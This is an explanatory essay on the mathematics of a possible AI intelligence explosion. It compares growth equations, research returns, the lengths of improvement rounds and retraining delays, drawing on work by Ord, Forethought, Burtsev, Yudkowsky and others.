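The colleague finds the same kind of equation with a new exponent, 1 + (p − 1)/c. The change of scale divides the exponent's distance from 1 by c but keeps the exponent on the same side of 1. If p is 2 and c is 10, the new exponent is 1.1. Two people who disagree about whether p is 2 or 1.1 may therefore be describing the same growth on different scales, but no rescaling of this kind can reconcile 1.1 with 0.9.

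Whether k is above 1 depends on the scale. The fourth roots of 1, 4, 9, 16 and 25 are 1, 1.41, 1.73, 2 and 2.24, with gains of 0.41, 0.32, 0.27 and 0.24. Because these gains shrink, k is below 1 on this scale, although it was above 1 for the same growth on the original scale. The exponent changes from 0.5 to −1 but stays below 1.

Taking a logarithm is a more drastic change, because the result no longer follows a power law. But if A goes to infinity at a finite date, so does its logarithm, and so does A measured on any other increasing scale with no upper limit. For the measurement to reach any given value, however large, A only has to reach some finite level, which it does before that date.

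Growth that is faster than exponential but not singular lacks this protection. Ord gives the example of a system whose monthly growth rate is 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), which overtakes every exponential but is finite at every date. Its logarithm, 0.05t², grows as the square of time, which is slower than exponential.

This kind of growth cannot occur under dA/dt = aA^p, where everything faster than exponential is singular. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the formula. For a more general rule, dA/dt = f(A), the time that each small gain takes is the size of the gain divided by f(A), so the time needed to reach infinity is

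t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from the starting level to infinity

If f(A) is A², the total is finite. If f(A) is A × log A, the total is infinite, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential without ever reaching a vertical line. Ord thinks that such a rule could arise if A were the number of AI researchers and each contributed in proportion to the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. He admits that it is a narrow target, which wasted effort or a shortage of new ideas could easily cause a real process to miss. (The target becomes much wider once the model allows for the time that each round of improvement takes.)

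### Jones's research equation

The exponent p combines the help that better AI gives to research with the rising difficulty of finding further improvements. Most recent models separate the two with an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

In Jones's model, A is the productivity of the economy and L is the amount of research labour. The constant δ sets how productive each researcher is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for researchers duplicating work or getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.6, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of only 2^0.6, or about 1.5.

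The exponent β allows for ideas getting harder to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A shows its effect:

growth rate of A = δL^λ / A^β

If β is 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve by about 29%. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives examples from AI of discoveries that researchers have already made and can't make again: removing duplicated text from web training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of data.

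With a fixed number of researchers, growth in A slows down for as long as β is above zero. To keep the growth rate steady, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. If L grows at n% a year and A at g% a year, this requires λn = βg, or

g = (λ/β) × n

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research. With an r of 1.2, a research workforce that grows by 10% a year eventually makes A grow by 12% a year. Cumulative research input, the total person-years of research ever done, also grows by 10% a year in the long run, so r is usually defined as the number of times A doubles when cumulative input doubles once.

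The equation does not fit every measure of progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) suggests choosing a measure for which exponential growth in research should eventually lead to exponential growth in A. If a chess program gains a steady number of Elo points each year while the effort behind it grows exponentially, the exponential of its Elo rating would be a better choice for A than the rating itself. This rule is helpful, but it assumes that some version of the measure obeys Jones's equation, and the data are often too sparse to check this.

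### When AI does the research

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, uses a toy model to show what changes when the researchers are AI systems. A fixed set of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, the AI's efficiency has doubled, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires 6 papers and the one after that 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Each takes longer than the last because the number of papers required triples while the number of researchers only doubles.

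If the number of papers needed for each doubling rises by only half each time, from 2 to 3 to 4.5, the doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.125 months, and infinitely many of them fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both versions, but progress accelerates if the work required for each doubling rises by less than a factor of two, and slows if it rises by more. The value of r is about 0.63 in the slowing version and about 1.7 in the accelerating one.

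Jones's equation gives the same result in general. If AI does all the research, the amount of research labour is

L = CA

where C is the computing that runs the AI researchers and A is the amount of research that each unit of computing can do. If C stays fixed, substituting CA for L gives

dA/dt = δ(CA)^λ A^(1−β) = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β)

Since δC^λ is a constant, this is the growth equation with

p = 1 + λ − β

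So p exceeds 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, or equivalently when r exceeds 1. If research labour grows by 10% a year, efficiency eventually grows by 10r% a year, and with the chips fixed, so does the supply of AI research labour. That growth is 12% when r is 1.2 and 8% when r is 0.8. Of all the quantities in recent models, r is therefore the closest to a k measured in doublings.

The notation can confuse anyone who reads several of these papers. Ord writes r for the exponent called p here, while most other writers use r for λ/β. The two are always on the same side of 1, since p − 1 = β(r − 1), but they usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, Ord's r is 1.1 and the more common r is 1.2.

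The threshold at r = 1 also depends on measuring A as research done per unit of computing. Replacing A with its square would halve β and double r, so an r of 0.8 would become 1.6. The loop would still slow down, because research labour would be proportional to the square root of the new measure. Tadepalli deals with this by letting A stand for technology in general, which has no natural units, and adding an exponent η for how steeply research per unit of computing rises with A. The threshold then applies to λη/β, in which any change of scale cancels out.

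This matters when estimating r from data. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* bases some of its estimates on the computing needed to train an image-recognition system, and others on the amount of practice a game-playing system needs. Neither measures the computing needed to run an AI researcher, so an r above 1 for either does not show that the loop would accelerate.

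Fixing C isolates the software loop, but AI could also improve chip design or help to build more chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill add together the values of r for these loops. As an invented example, if 10% growth in research labour produced 8% growth in software efficiency and 5% growth in chip performance, the supply of AI research labour would grow by about 13%, although neither loop could accelerate alone. A new generation of chips takes much longer to arrive than new software, however. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a network of research sectors and to the money that higher output makes available for research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if all these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simple simulation, full automation of software research and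 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years.

### Two cases near the threshold

If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, then r is 1.2 and p is 1.1. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the one before. All the doublings together take 1/(1 − 0.933), or about 15, times as long as the first. If λ is 0.4 instead, r is 0.8, p is 0.9, and each doubling takes about 1.07 times as long as the one before. The table compares these cases with an r of exactly 1, using the length of the first doubling as the unit of time.

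| Gain in efficiency | r = 1.2 | r = 1 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 doublings (about a thousandfold) | 7.5 | 10 | 14 |
| 20 doublings (about a millionfold) | 11 | 20 | 42 |
| 50 doublings | 14.5 | 50 | 432 |
| Infinitely many | 15 | never | never |

If the first doubling takes six months, a thousandfold gain takes about 3.7 years with an r of 1.2 and seven years with an r of 0.8. That is a large difference to anyone trying to prepare, but much smaller than the words "explosion" and "fizzle" suggest. The curves move much further apart after that, but only if efficiency can keep doubling.

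How fast the doublings speed up or slow down depends on λ − β, which r alone does not determine, so two groups could agree on r and still expect very different dates. An r of 1.2 could also come from a λ of 1 and a β of 0.83. Each doubling would then take 0.89 of the time of the last, and the infinite series would take only about nine times as long as the first doubling.

Forethought works through an example in which no effort is duplicated, r is 0.7 and efficiency first doubles in a month. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Although progress slows, efficiency still improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year.

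### Why r need not stay constant

All these curves depend on λ and β staying the same however far efficiency rises, which simplifies the algebra but cannot be true forever. If there is a limit to how much research a given set of chips can do, r must fall to zero at that limit, as Burtsev's reproduction number does. Jones's equation has no such limit. Its diminishing returns are the same at every scale, so they can slow growth but never stop it. Growth with an r above 1 can therefore only be the steep part of an S-shaped curve.

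Ord lists several places where the curve might level off. Even a perfect reasoner would have to do experiments to learn about the world. Well before that point, progress could run into the limits of neural networks, silicon chips or the available training data. It could also stall because of some weakness in the AI systems that began the process. Progress could be explosive and still stop at one of these lower limits, without producing anything close to the best possible mind.

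Forethought argues that the ceiling probably isn't just above the first systems able to automate AI research. Humans are presumably the first species on Earth capable of science, and there is no reason to think they are the most intelligent one possible. Forethought also expects training such systems to take orders of magnitude more computation than a human brain performs while growing up, which suggests that efficiency could improve a lot. These are reasonable grounds for expecting some room for improvement, but they are weak evidence about how r behaves on the way up, and r could drop below 1 long before efficiency reached any physical limit.

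The amount of headroom may matter more than the exact value of r. If the limit is ten doublings away, the table shows that an r of 1.2 reaches it in about half the time an r of 0.8 takes, but both reach it, and the infinite series doesn't matter. If the limit is fifty doublings away, the climb takes 14.5 times as long as the first doubling with an r of 1.2, and more than 400 times as long with an r of 0.8.

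Handing research over to AI could also change λ. A million copies of one model might all have the same ideas, which would make duplication worse than it is among people. But they might share results instantly and divide up the work better than any human team. Nobody has data on research by such a workforce, and estimates of r come almost entirely from periods when people did the research and had more computing power every year.

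For these reasons, measuring r over a limited range cannot settle whether growth is heading for infinity. Ord points out that the condition for singular growth concerns the entire range, so strong returns over one stretch can make up for weak returns over another, and weak returns can offset strong ones. He still treats a p above 1 over some range as evidence for an explosion, and suggests watching how the exponent changes as well as its current value.

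### Efficiency and intelligence

L = CA treats a better AI only as a larger number of researchers, which is why Ord calls the result an efficiency explosion. He regards the model as something of a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably do so whenever that was more productive. The model does not describe how intelligence itself would grow.

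Forethought tries to include intelligence by converting it into efficiency. An improvement in capability counts as one doubling if it raises the AI systems' research output as much as doubling their efficiency would. This assumes that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He reasonably finds this implausible.

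His own model divides research into many tasks that all contribute to the result. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much it gets done per unit of computing on the tasks within its reach. Suppose that every task is indispensable and that AI can do 90% of them. People can then concentrate on the remaining tenth and get through ten times as much of it as before. Research can speed up at most tenfold, however efficient the AI becomes. At 99% the ceiling is a hundredfold. (It is higher if doing more of one task can partly make up for doing less of another.)

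This replaces the single return r with two. The efficiency return is how many times the supply of AI research labour doubles when cumulative research doubles, and the capability return is how many times the ceiling doubles. Lasting acceleration requires both to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If only capability improves fast enough, a fixed stock of computing has to cover more and more tasks, and total research labour hardly grows.

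In this model, AI never takes over every task, but growth can still be explosive if the human share shrinks quickly enough. The model can therefore be used to study the loop before full automation, which the simpler model cannot. But Tadepalli also assumes that efficiency and the human share respond to better technology in the same proportions at every level, so the doubts about a constant r apply to both returns. He still treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within each task, which he finds easier to accept than for research as a whole. That seems fair for writing test code, but when choosing which problem to study, a thousand mediocre suggestions may be worth less than one good one.

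## How long each round takes

Even an exact value of k would not say how fast AI will improve, because k counts gains per round and a round might last an hour or a decade. If every round takes the same time T, the gains double in size every

T × ln 2 / ln k

If each unit of gain unlocks 1.1 further units in the next round (k = 1.1), the gain per round doubles every 7.3 rounds. That is about a week if a round takes a day and about seven years if it takes a year. Halving the length of a round speeds up growth as much as squaring k does.

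### Prompt and delayed neutrons

With a k of 1.0006, Fermi's pile doubled its neutron level every two minutes. Yudkowsky attributes this slow pace to delayed neutrons. A splitting uranium atom releases most of its neutrons, called prompt neutrons, at once, but on average about 0.6% come out later, as fragments of the atom break down further. If k had been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

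Because k is the same in both cases, a doubling takes about 1,155 rounds in each. The average round therefore lasted about a tenth of a second in the real pile, and would have lasted less than a ten-thousandth of a second with prompt neutrons alone. The few neutrons in every thousand that arrived late slowed the reaction by a factor of 1,200.

The range of k in which the reaction grew slowly was also narrow. Counting only prompt neutrons, the pile's k was 0.9946, so delayed neutrons limited how fast the reaction could grow. If the team had raised the total k to about 1.0066, prompt neutrons alone would have had a k of 1.0006, and the doubling time would have dropped from minutes to about a tenth of a second. Someone extrapolating from the pile's earlier behaviour would not have predicted this drop.

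In AI research, too, a gain can feed back quickly or slowly. Suppose, using invented figures, that one unit of gain brings 0.8 further units after three months through better software, and 0.3 after two years through better chips. The total k is 1.1, but the gains double only about every five years, because the loop can't sustain itself without the slower gains from chips. If the whole 1.1 came through software, they would double in less than two years.

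Yudkowsky borrows the term "prompt critical" for an AI that can reinvest its gains on short timescales, without first building new chip factories. His explosion scenario requires k to be above 1 for these fast improvements alone, which is a stronger claim than k being above 1 for AI development as a whole.

Yudkowsky expects a capable AI to prefer the quick routes. An investment that returns 1.001-fold every hour grows roughly 6,300-fold over the 8,760 hours in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold in a year. This assumes that the gains can be reinvested at the same rate all year. The hourly investment takes 192 days to reach 100-fold, so if the opportunities run out sooner, the yearly one returns more. Yudkowsky accepts that changes to an AI's code will eventually hit a ceiling, but he thinks the AI would still have a strong incentive to get as far as it could that way before turning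 to factories, with rented computing as an intermediate option.

### Improvement in steps

The continuous growth equation, dA/dt = aA^p, does not include the length of a round, so each improvement speeds up research immediately. Ord argues that this simplification matters a great deal because real feedback comes in steps. When a microphone picks up a speaker 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the volume rises in steps. Those steps are short enough for a continuous equation to work well, but in AI a step might last months or years.

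Suppose a system at level A adds f(A) in each round, so that the next level is A + f(A). If f(A) is A², the continuous version is the growth equation with p = 2, and A goes from 1 to infinity in one unit of time. If the system instead improves in rounds of one unit each, A is only 2 at that point. Later rounds take it to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The number of digits roughly doubles each round, but A is always finite.

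If every round takes a month, only finitely many rounds fit in before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so the total gain by that date is finite however steeply the gains grow. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, even one second.

Ord calls the time that one trip round the loop takes the generation time, and lets it vary from round to round. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the lengths of the rounds, and G₁, G₂, G₃ and so on the gains. His theorem is that growth is singular, meaning that A reaches infinity at a finite date, if and only if

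- T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, and
- G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … grows without limit.

If the lengths of the rounds have a finite total, all the rounds are over by a certain date. If the gains also add up without limit, A passes any given level after a finite number of rounds, and so before that date. Both conditions are necessary. If the lengths have no finite total, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, and if the gains have a finite total, A never rises above its starting level plus that total.

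For intelligence to grow without limit in a finite time, the lengths of the rounds must add up to a finite total, and the gains must add up without limit. Shrinking rounds meet the first condition only if they shrink fast enough. Rounds of length 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on add up to 2, but rounds of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on add up without limit. The gains don't have to grow to meet the second condition. They can stay at one unit per round, or even shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on.

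A falling doubling time is therefore a poor sign of singular growth. When f(A) is A² and every round takes a month, each round contains more doublings than the last, so the doubling time falls towards zero, yet A never becomes infinite. Similarly, an r above 1 in the research equation means that progress accelerates, but growth is singular only if the length of each round also falls towards zero.

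The theorem is a poor guide to which process is faster over any period that matters, though, as two of Ord's examples show. In one, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A, which is not singular. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 and adds only 1/n, which is singular. Starting from 1, the first process exceeds a 600-digit number after four rounds, or about two units of time. By then the second has reached only about 3, and it needs about a hundred units of time to reach its vertical line.

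### Solomonoff's four years

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion driven by shrinking rounds in 1985. Suppose that computing speeds double every two years and that AI systems take over the research behind this. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

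Ord notes that this example satisfies his theorem because its rounds shrink towards zero. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the total time can be finite even if speeds don't double each round. If the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, the rounds take 1, ¼, ⅑ and so on of the first round's time, and the total is about 1.64 times the first round's time. If the nth generation is only n times as fast, the total grows without limit.

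In Solomonoff's series, the tenth doubling would take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. In that time, someone would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips. Ord adds that progress in chips has needed more and more researchers and money, so AI that only matched today's research effort would not sustain the doublings.

If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four doublings still take three years and nine months in total. After that, speed doubles every three months, a 16-fold increase each year. Speed no longer becomes infinite in a finite time, but progress is still far faster than anything in the history of computing.

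### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

Growth can also be faster than exponential without reaching infinity in finite time, as under the continuous rule dA/dt = A log A. If B = log A, the equation becomes dB/dt = B, so the logarithm of A grows exponentially. Starting from 10, A squares at equal intervals, reaching 100, 10,000, 100 million, and 10^16.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil thought this form more plausible than a power of A above 1, partly because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. It is a narrow case among continuous equations, but Ord shows that when improvement comes in rounds with a minimum length, every rule in which f(A) grows faster than A gives growth of this middle kind. He regards it as the default.

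Suppose k is 1.1, so each doubling leads to 1.1 further doublings in the next round. If the first round brings one doubling and every round takes three months, there will have been about 16 doublings after two and a half years, a gain of roughly 60,000-fold, and about 57 after five years. When rounds take a fixed time, a k above 1 gives enormous growth with no finite date at which it ends.

### What sets the length of a round in AI

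In Ord's examples of feedback loops in AI, the length of a round ranges from decades to seconds. Replacing extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, might take decades. Improving pretraining, the first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Redesigning a scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, can take seconds.

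The shortest loops will not necessarily determine the overall speed of improvement. An agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, and Ord expects the gains to run out quickly. He thinks each kind of loop could become substantially faster but probably has some minimum time.

If so, an explosion might go through several phases. Progress starts at the exponential pace that human researchers set. As AI takes over more of the work, rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. Once rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, now at a pace set by machines, until it slows near some upper limit. This assumes that each round multiplies ability by a constant factor, which Ord finds plausible but does not try to show.

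In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that the period of self-improvement before superintelligence might last months or years, or days or seconds. A processor can do a lot in seconds because it performs billions of operations per second, whereas a neuron needs at least a millisecond to recover after firing. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours reports in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* that few people now find an overnight explosion plausible, because experiments and training runs take time, but it considers a timescale of months possible. The change fits how AI has developed, since an AI that has to train a successor cannot finish a round in seconds, as one that rewrites its own code might.

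### Can training runs keep getting shorter?

Training is the part of the round that researchers have studied most closely. Forethought estimated in *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that a leading training run takes about three months and that major models come one to two years apart. The note, which Forethought describes as rough, covers the case where AI systems do all the research but must retrain each new generation from scratch.

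Its central estimate is that, without retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to a p of 1.2 in the growth equation. With retraining, doubling the overall pace also requires training to take half as long. Developers can achieve this by using one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the computing. The pace then doubles after about six doublings, and p falls to about 1.17. If one doubling would otherwise have been enough, retraining raises the number to two and cuts p from 2 to 1.5. So retraining slows the acceleration, especially when it would have been very fast, but never reverses it.

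Forethought uses the same idea in its longer report on software. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a company could cut its training runs to a third of their length and still have a tenfold gain left for larger systems. The report concludes that training time would probably delay a software explosion but not prevent it.

The delay could still be long if automation comes suddenly. In a second model, Forethought assumes that when AI takes over the research, training runs have not become shorter and software progress is already about ten times as fast as in 2025. The table gives the number of months until efficiency becomes infinite in this model.

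| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 30 days | First run takes 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining makes an intelligence explosion take two to three and a half times as long. Forethought infers that the explosion is unlikely to take less than ten months unless companies shorten their training runs beforehand or find large gains that need no retraining, such as better prompting, better tools or cheaper ways to run existing models.

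These figures all run to infinity, so by Ord's theorem they depend on training times that shrink to zero. Ord expects training times to reach a minimum instead, and Forethought doesn't claim that efficiency will become infinite. The effect of a minimum depends on how much efficiency has grown by the time training reaches it. Under Forethought's central estimate, each halving of training time comes with six doublings of efficiency, so cutting a run from 100 days to ten would come with about 20 doublings, or a millionfold gain. If each halving came with only two doublings, the same cut would come with a hundredfold gain. A minimum training time would therefore restrain the fastest explosions early on, while a slower one might run out of possible software improvements first.

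Both calculations assume that developers can always spread a training run over more chips. If they can't, halving the computation may not halve the training time, and Forethought accepts that retraining could then slow progress much more. On the other hand, its simple analysis assumes that research stops during training, whereas in practice researchers keep working.

### Delay in Burtsev's model

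Burtsev's model separates the reproduction number, R, from the delay, τ, which is the time between an improvement in AI and the resulting boost to research. The delay includes testing and deployment as well as training, so a laboratory could shorten its training runs and still wait months for a review.

Burtsev finds that the delay has no effect on whether a small improvement sets off growing or shrinking further gains. That depends only on whether R is above 1. The delay does limit how fast the gains can grow. However much effort goes into research, their growth rate cannot exceed

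ln R / τ

which is the rate for multiplying by R once in every period of τ. If R is 1.2 and τ is half a year, the gains can't double in less than 1.9 years.

Extra effort brings the system closer to this limit but cannot move it. With those values, for example, the gains from one improvement might double every 5.5 years. With ten times the research throughput, Burtsev's equation gives a doubling time of about 2.3 years. Beyond that point, almost the only ways to go faster are to shorten the delay or raise R.

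Progress can be fast even with a fixed delay, because a single round may bring a very large gain. Burtsev simulates the progression from human-level AI (0.5) to superintelligence (0.8) on a scale where 1 is the limit of the current approach. The delay is always half a year. The progression takes 72 years without feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest feedback he tries. Because 0.45 years is shorter than the delay, the systems that speed up research throughout this period in the model are all ones that were still below human level.

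A shorter delay also does not always mean a faster climb, because sharing results can make up for a slower cycle. In another set of simulations, closed laboratories with a delay of 0.3 years take 6.1 years to complete the climb, while laboratories that share their results widely take 2.8 years with a delay of 0.5 years.

Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback in these scenarios to produce different kinds of growth, and the half-year delay is his assumption about how long a research cycle plausibly takes. Laboratories could at least supply better figures for the delay. Ord suggests requiring them to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

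## One-off gains, and improvements that make further spending pay

The series 1 + k + k² + … assumes that each gain helps to bring about another, but some gains don't. If engineers notice that their training code does the same calculation twice, they can delete the duplicate and halve their computing bill, but they can only do this once, and the next saving is no easier to find. A one-off gain like this makes the system better or cheaper but contributes nothing to k.

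A gain of the same size can also make the next investment more valuable. Suppose the halved bill makes it worthwhile to train a much larger model, and that better training methods benefit a company more when its models are larger. The engineers then have a stronger reason to look for another saving. Nobody could distinguish the two cases on the day the bill halves, because they differ only in what happens afterward.

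This distinction weakens the main historical example of large returns to intelligence, which is how much more people accomplish than chimpanzees do. If most of that difference came from steps that a species can take only once, it is a poor guide to what a still better mind would gain.

### Language and the division of credit

Better individual brains are only part of the reason that humans landed on the Moon and chimpanzees did not. Humans are also far more numerous and communicate far better. Yudkowsky, who argues both sides of the question in his 2013 paper, compares dividing the credit among these causes to working out how the parts of an investment portfolio performed. If the portfolio returned 20%, then the better its stocks did, the worse its bonds must have done. Likewise, the more we attribute nuclear weapons to a large population or to writing, the less we can attribute them to better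 brains.

One objection is that these causes don't add up the way stocks and bonds do. Yudkowsky imagines linking chimpanzees' brains by computer so that they could pass skills directly to one another. They would probably not understand linear algebra even after a million years. Science needed both accumulated knowledge and minds that could use it. Taking away either would remove nearly all of the result, so there is no correct way to divide the credit.

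This objection does not refute the argument for a one-off gain. Speech and writing let thinking build up across populations and centuries, and a species can begin that accumulation only once. Perhaps beginning it required a certain quality of brain, but the accumulation then produced most of the gain. In that case, improving the brain further would not bring another gain of the same size, and neither would improving an AI that can already read everything people have written.

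### How far across the threshold?

Yudkowsky replies that humans may have barely crossed this threshold. If perfect accumulation is 100%, humans could be at 1% rather than 99%. We can talk, but we can't transfer a complete skill from one head to another or copy our best scientists. AI systems might do both, which he likens to having thousands of telepathic Einsteins.

He then gives a good counterargument, that going from 0% to 1% might multiply the returns far more than going from 1% to 99%. As a simple model, suppose each person in a population of 100 million can use all of their own thinking and a fixed share of everyone else's, and the returns depend on the most thinking any one person can use. With no sharing, that is one person's worth. Sharing 1% multiplies it by about a million, to a million people's worth. Going from 1% to 99% multiplies it by only about 99 more, to 99 million.

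This rule also reproduces two of Yudkowsky's comparisons. If a thousand people share 1% of their thinking, each has about 11 people's worth, which is more than each of 100 million people who share nothing. If the thousand share perfectly, each has a thousand people's worth, which is still far less than each of 100 million people who share 1%.

Yudkowsky notes that the result depends on the assumptions and noise or inefficiency would blur it. A different rule reverses it. If each generation adds one unit of knowledge and passes on a fixed share, s, of everything it has, the stock of knowledge settles at 1/(1 − s), the same formula as for a loop with k below 1.

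| Share passed on | Thinking pooled among 100 million people | Knowledge handed down the generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 1% | about 1 million | 1.01 |
| 99% | about 99 million | 100 |
| 100% | 100 million | no limit |

Under the second rule, the first 1% hardly matters, and almost all of the gain comes from stopping the last losses. Both rules are crude inventions, since real societies pool ideas among the living and also lose some of what earlier generations knew. The better guide depends on whether limits on pooling ideas or the loss of earlier knowledge held back human progress more, and nobody has measured that.

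Yudkowsky also asks why, if the threshold explains so much, the printing press and the industrial revolution that followed seemed to bring greater returns than speech or writing had. This suggests that better ways of accumulating knowledge kept producing gains long after people began accumulating it. But the industrial revolution came about three centuries after the press, and coal and trade may also explain its returns, so the portfolio problem applies here too.

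### A threshold of generality

General thinking might be another threshold that humans have already crossed. People can grasp concepts that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven. According to the "General Intelligence Theorem" in Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002), any mind at the human level can think about anything thinkable. Egan's future therefore has no superintelligences, even though human-level minds run on fast computers. If the theorem were true, minds at the human level could gain nothing more by widening the range of problems they can think about.

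The likely inspiration is the universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. According to the Church–Turing thesis, any machine that can simulate one can also simulate a vast class of other systems, which seems to include everything that obeys the laws of physics. Such a machine may be slow, but with enough time and memory it can compute whatever any other computer can. Similarly, a mind might be either fully general or not general at all.

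Yudkowsky finds the argument from universality much weaker than the argument from language. Many people have tried and failed to learn linear algebra. Someone who could never learn it could still simulate John von Neumann by hand on an endless paper tape, if they were immortal and never got bored. They still would not understand linear algebra, because the concepts would be on the tape and not in their head. An immortal mouse would also count as universal in this sense. Universality concerns what is possible with unlimited time, whereas k depends on what a mind can do in one round.

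If there is a real threshold of generality, Yudkowsky thinks it belongs to minds that can quickly give themselves suitable concepts for almost any solvable problem, perhaps by rewriting their own code. Humans are well short of that. The best remaining argument for Egan's theorem is that science might run out before anything important requires more than human powers of abstraction. Every future technology we can imagine does seem within our grasp, but this is weak evidence because we would have trouble imagining one that wasn't.

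### Every invention happens once

Together, these arguments explain most of the gap between humans and chimpanzees as the result of crossing two thresholds. Crossing one allowed large numbers of people to share knowledge, and crossing the other allowed some of them to learn algebra. That leaves little of the gap to be explained by larger brains or better mental algorithms, the kinds of improvement that an AI could go on making.

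Yudkowsky answers that all gains are one-off in a sense, since "you cannot invent the steam engine twice", but inventions keep coming, and anyone who expects them to stop at a particular point needs a reason. He readily believes that our ancestors crossed some thresholds. He is less willing to believe that a species as young as ours is already 99% of the way over one, and he is extremely sceptical that every large threshold is in the past. Humans cannot expand onto new hardware, edit their own source code, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. Each of these abilities looks like a large gain that a mind could still make.

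This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that progress must end at the human level, but it doesn't show that k is above 1. Inventions can keep coming even if each one takes more work than the last. In his debate with Yudkowsky, Robin Hanson claimed that at most three bursts of mutual improvement among tools have ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He added that most tools need thousands of small insights, which usually accumulate in a large community of builders and users. On this view, new inventions keep arriving, but no single one makes the rest much easier.

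The exchange is unresolved because both sides can explain the same history. Yudkowsky admits that growth records can hardly confirm or refute a claim that some gain was one-off. Even a large future threshold would not settle the matter, since an AI could gain enormously from crossing it and then slow down. A more useful question is whether an improvement raises or lowers the return on the next investment.

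### Light bulbs, hot dogs and a million-dollar innovation

Yudkowsky gives three small examples of what can happen after an improvement. In the simplest, your rooms are already as bright as you want, and you switch to more efficient light bulbs. You spend less for the same brightness, but the gain ends there because you have no use for more light.

In the next example, there is plenty of demand, but one ingredient gets harder to make. Every meal needs one hot dog and one bun. A bun always takes 1 unit of effort, while the first hot dog takes 1 unit, the second 2, the third 3, and so on. Nine meals take 54 units, 45 for the hot dogs and 9 for the buns. Now suppose buns take no effort. Ten hot dogs take 55 units, so 54 units still make only nine meals.

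The same is true for any number of meals that the budget exactly covers, because free buns save one unit per meal and the next hot dog costs one unit more than that saving. If instead the cost of every hot dog fell by half, the same 54 units would buy twelve meals, with three units left over. How much an improvement adds to the total depends on whether it affects the part that needs more and more resources. Eliminating the computation needed for an AI's least demanding mental operation might therefore add nothing to the amount of research it can do.

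In the last example, a company can buy an innovation for $1 million that improves all its processes by 1%. Yudkowsky calls this a terrible investment for a $10 million company and a great one for a $1 billion company. If those figures are yearly costs, the small company saves $100,000 a year and recovers its money in ten years, while the large company saves $10 million a year and recovers it in about five weeks.

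The innovation is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from what each company already has to apply it to. With one year's savings, the large company could buy ten more innovations at the same price, if it could find them, while the small company would need a decade of savings to buy a second. Growth can therefore make improvements worth buying that weren't before, even if they are just as hard to discover.

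### Why better brains grew larger

The opposite of the light-bulb case is the Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently leads people to use more of it in total. It is named after the economist William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that better steam engines had increased Britain's coal consumption. Suppose that new bulbs give twice as much light for the same electricity. A household that then uses 50% more light cuts its lighting bill by a quarter, while one that uses three times as much light increases its bill by half.

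Yudkowsky finds the same effect in the evolution of the brain. The human brain uses about 20% of the body's energy, which could go to the immune system or other organs instead. Evolution tends to shift energy towards whichever use adds most to an animal's reproductive success, until a little extra energy would bring the same benefit everywhere. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same work with 19% of the body's energy. If more thinking would add little, as for a hunter who can already outwit a deer, natural selection should favour a smaller brain that does the same job. The brain should also shrink if some other part of it would take too much energy to expand.

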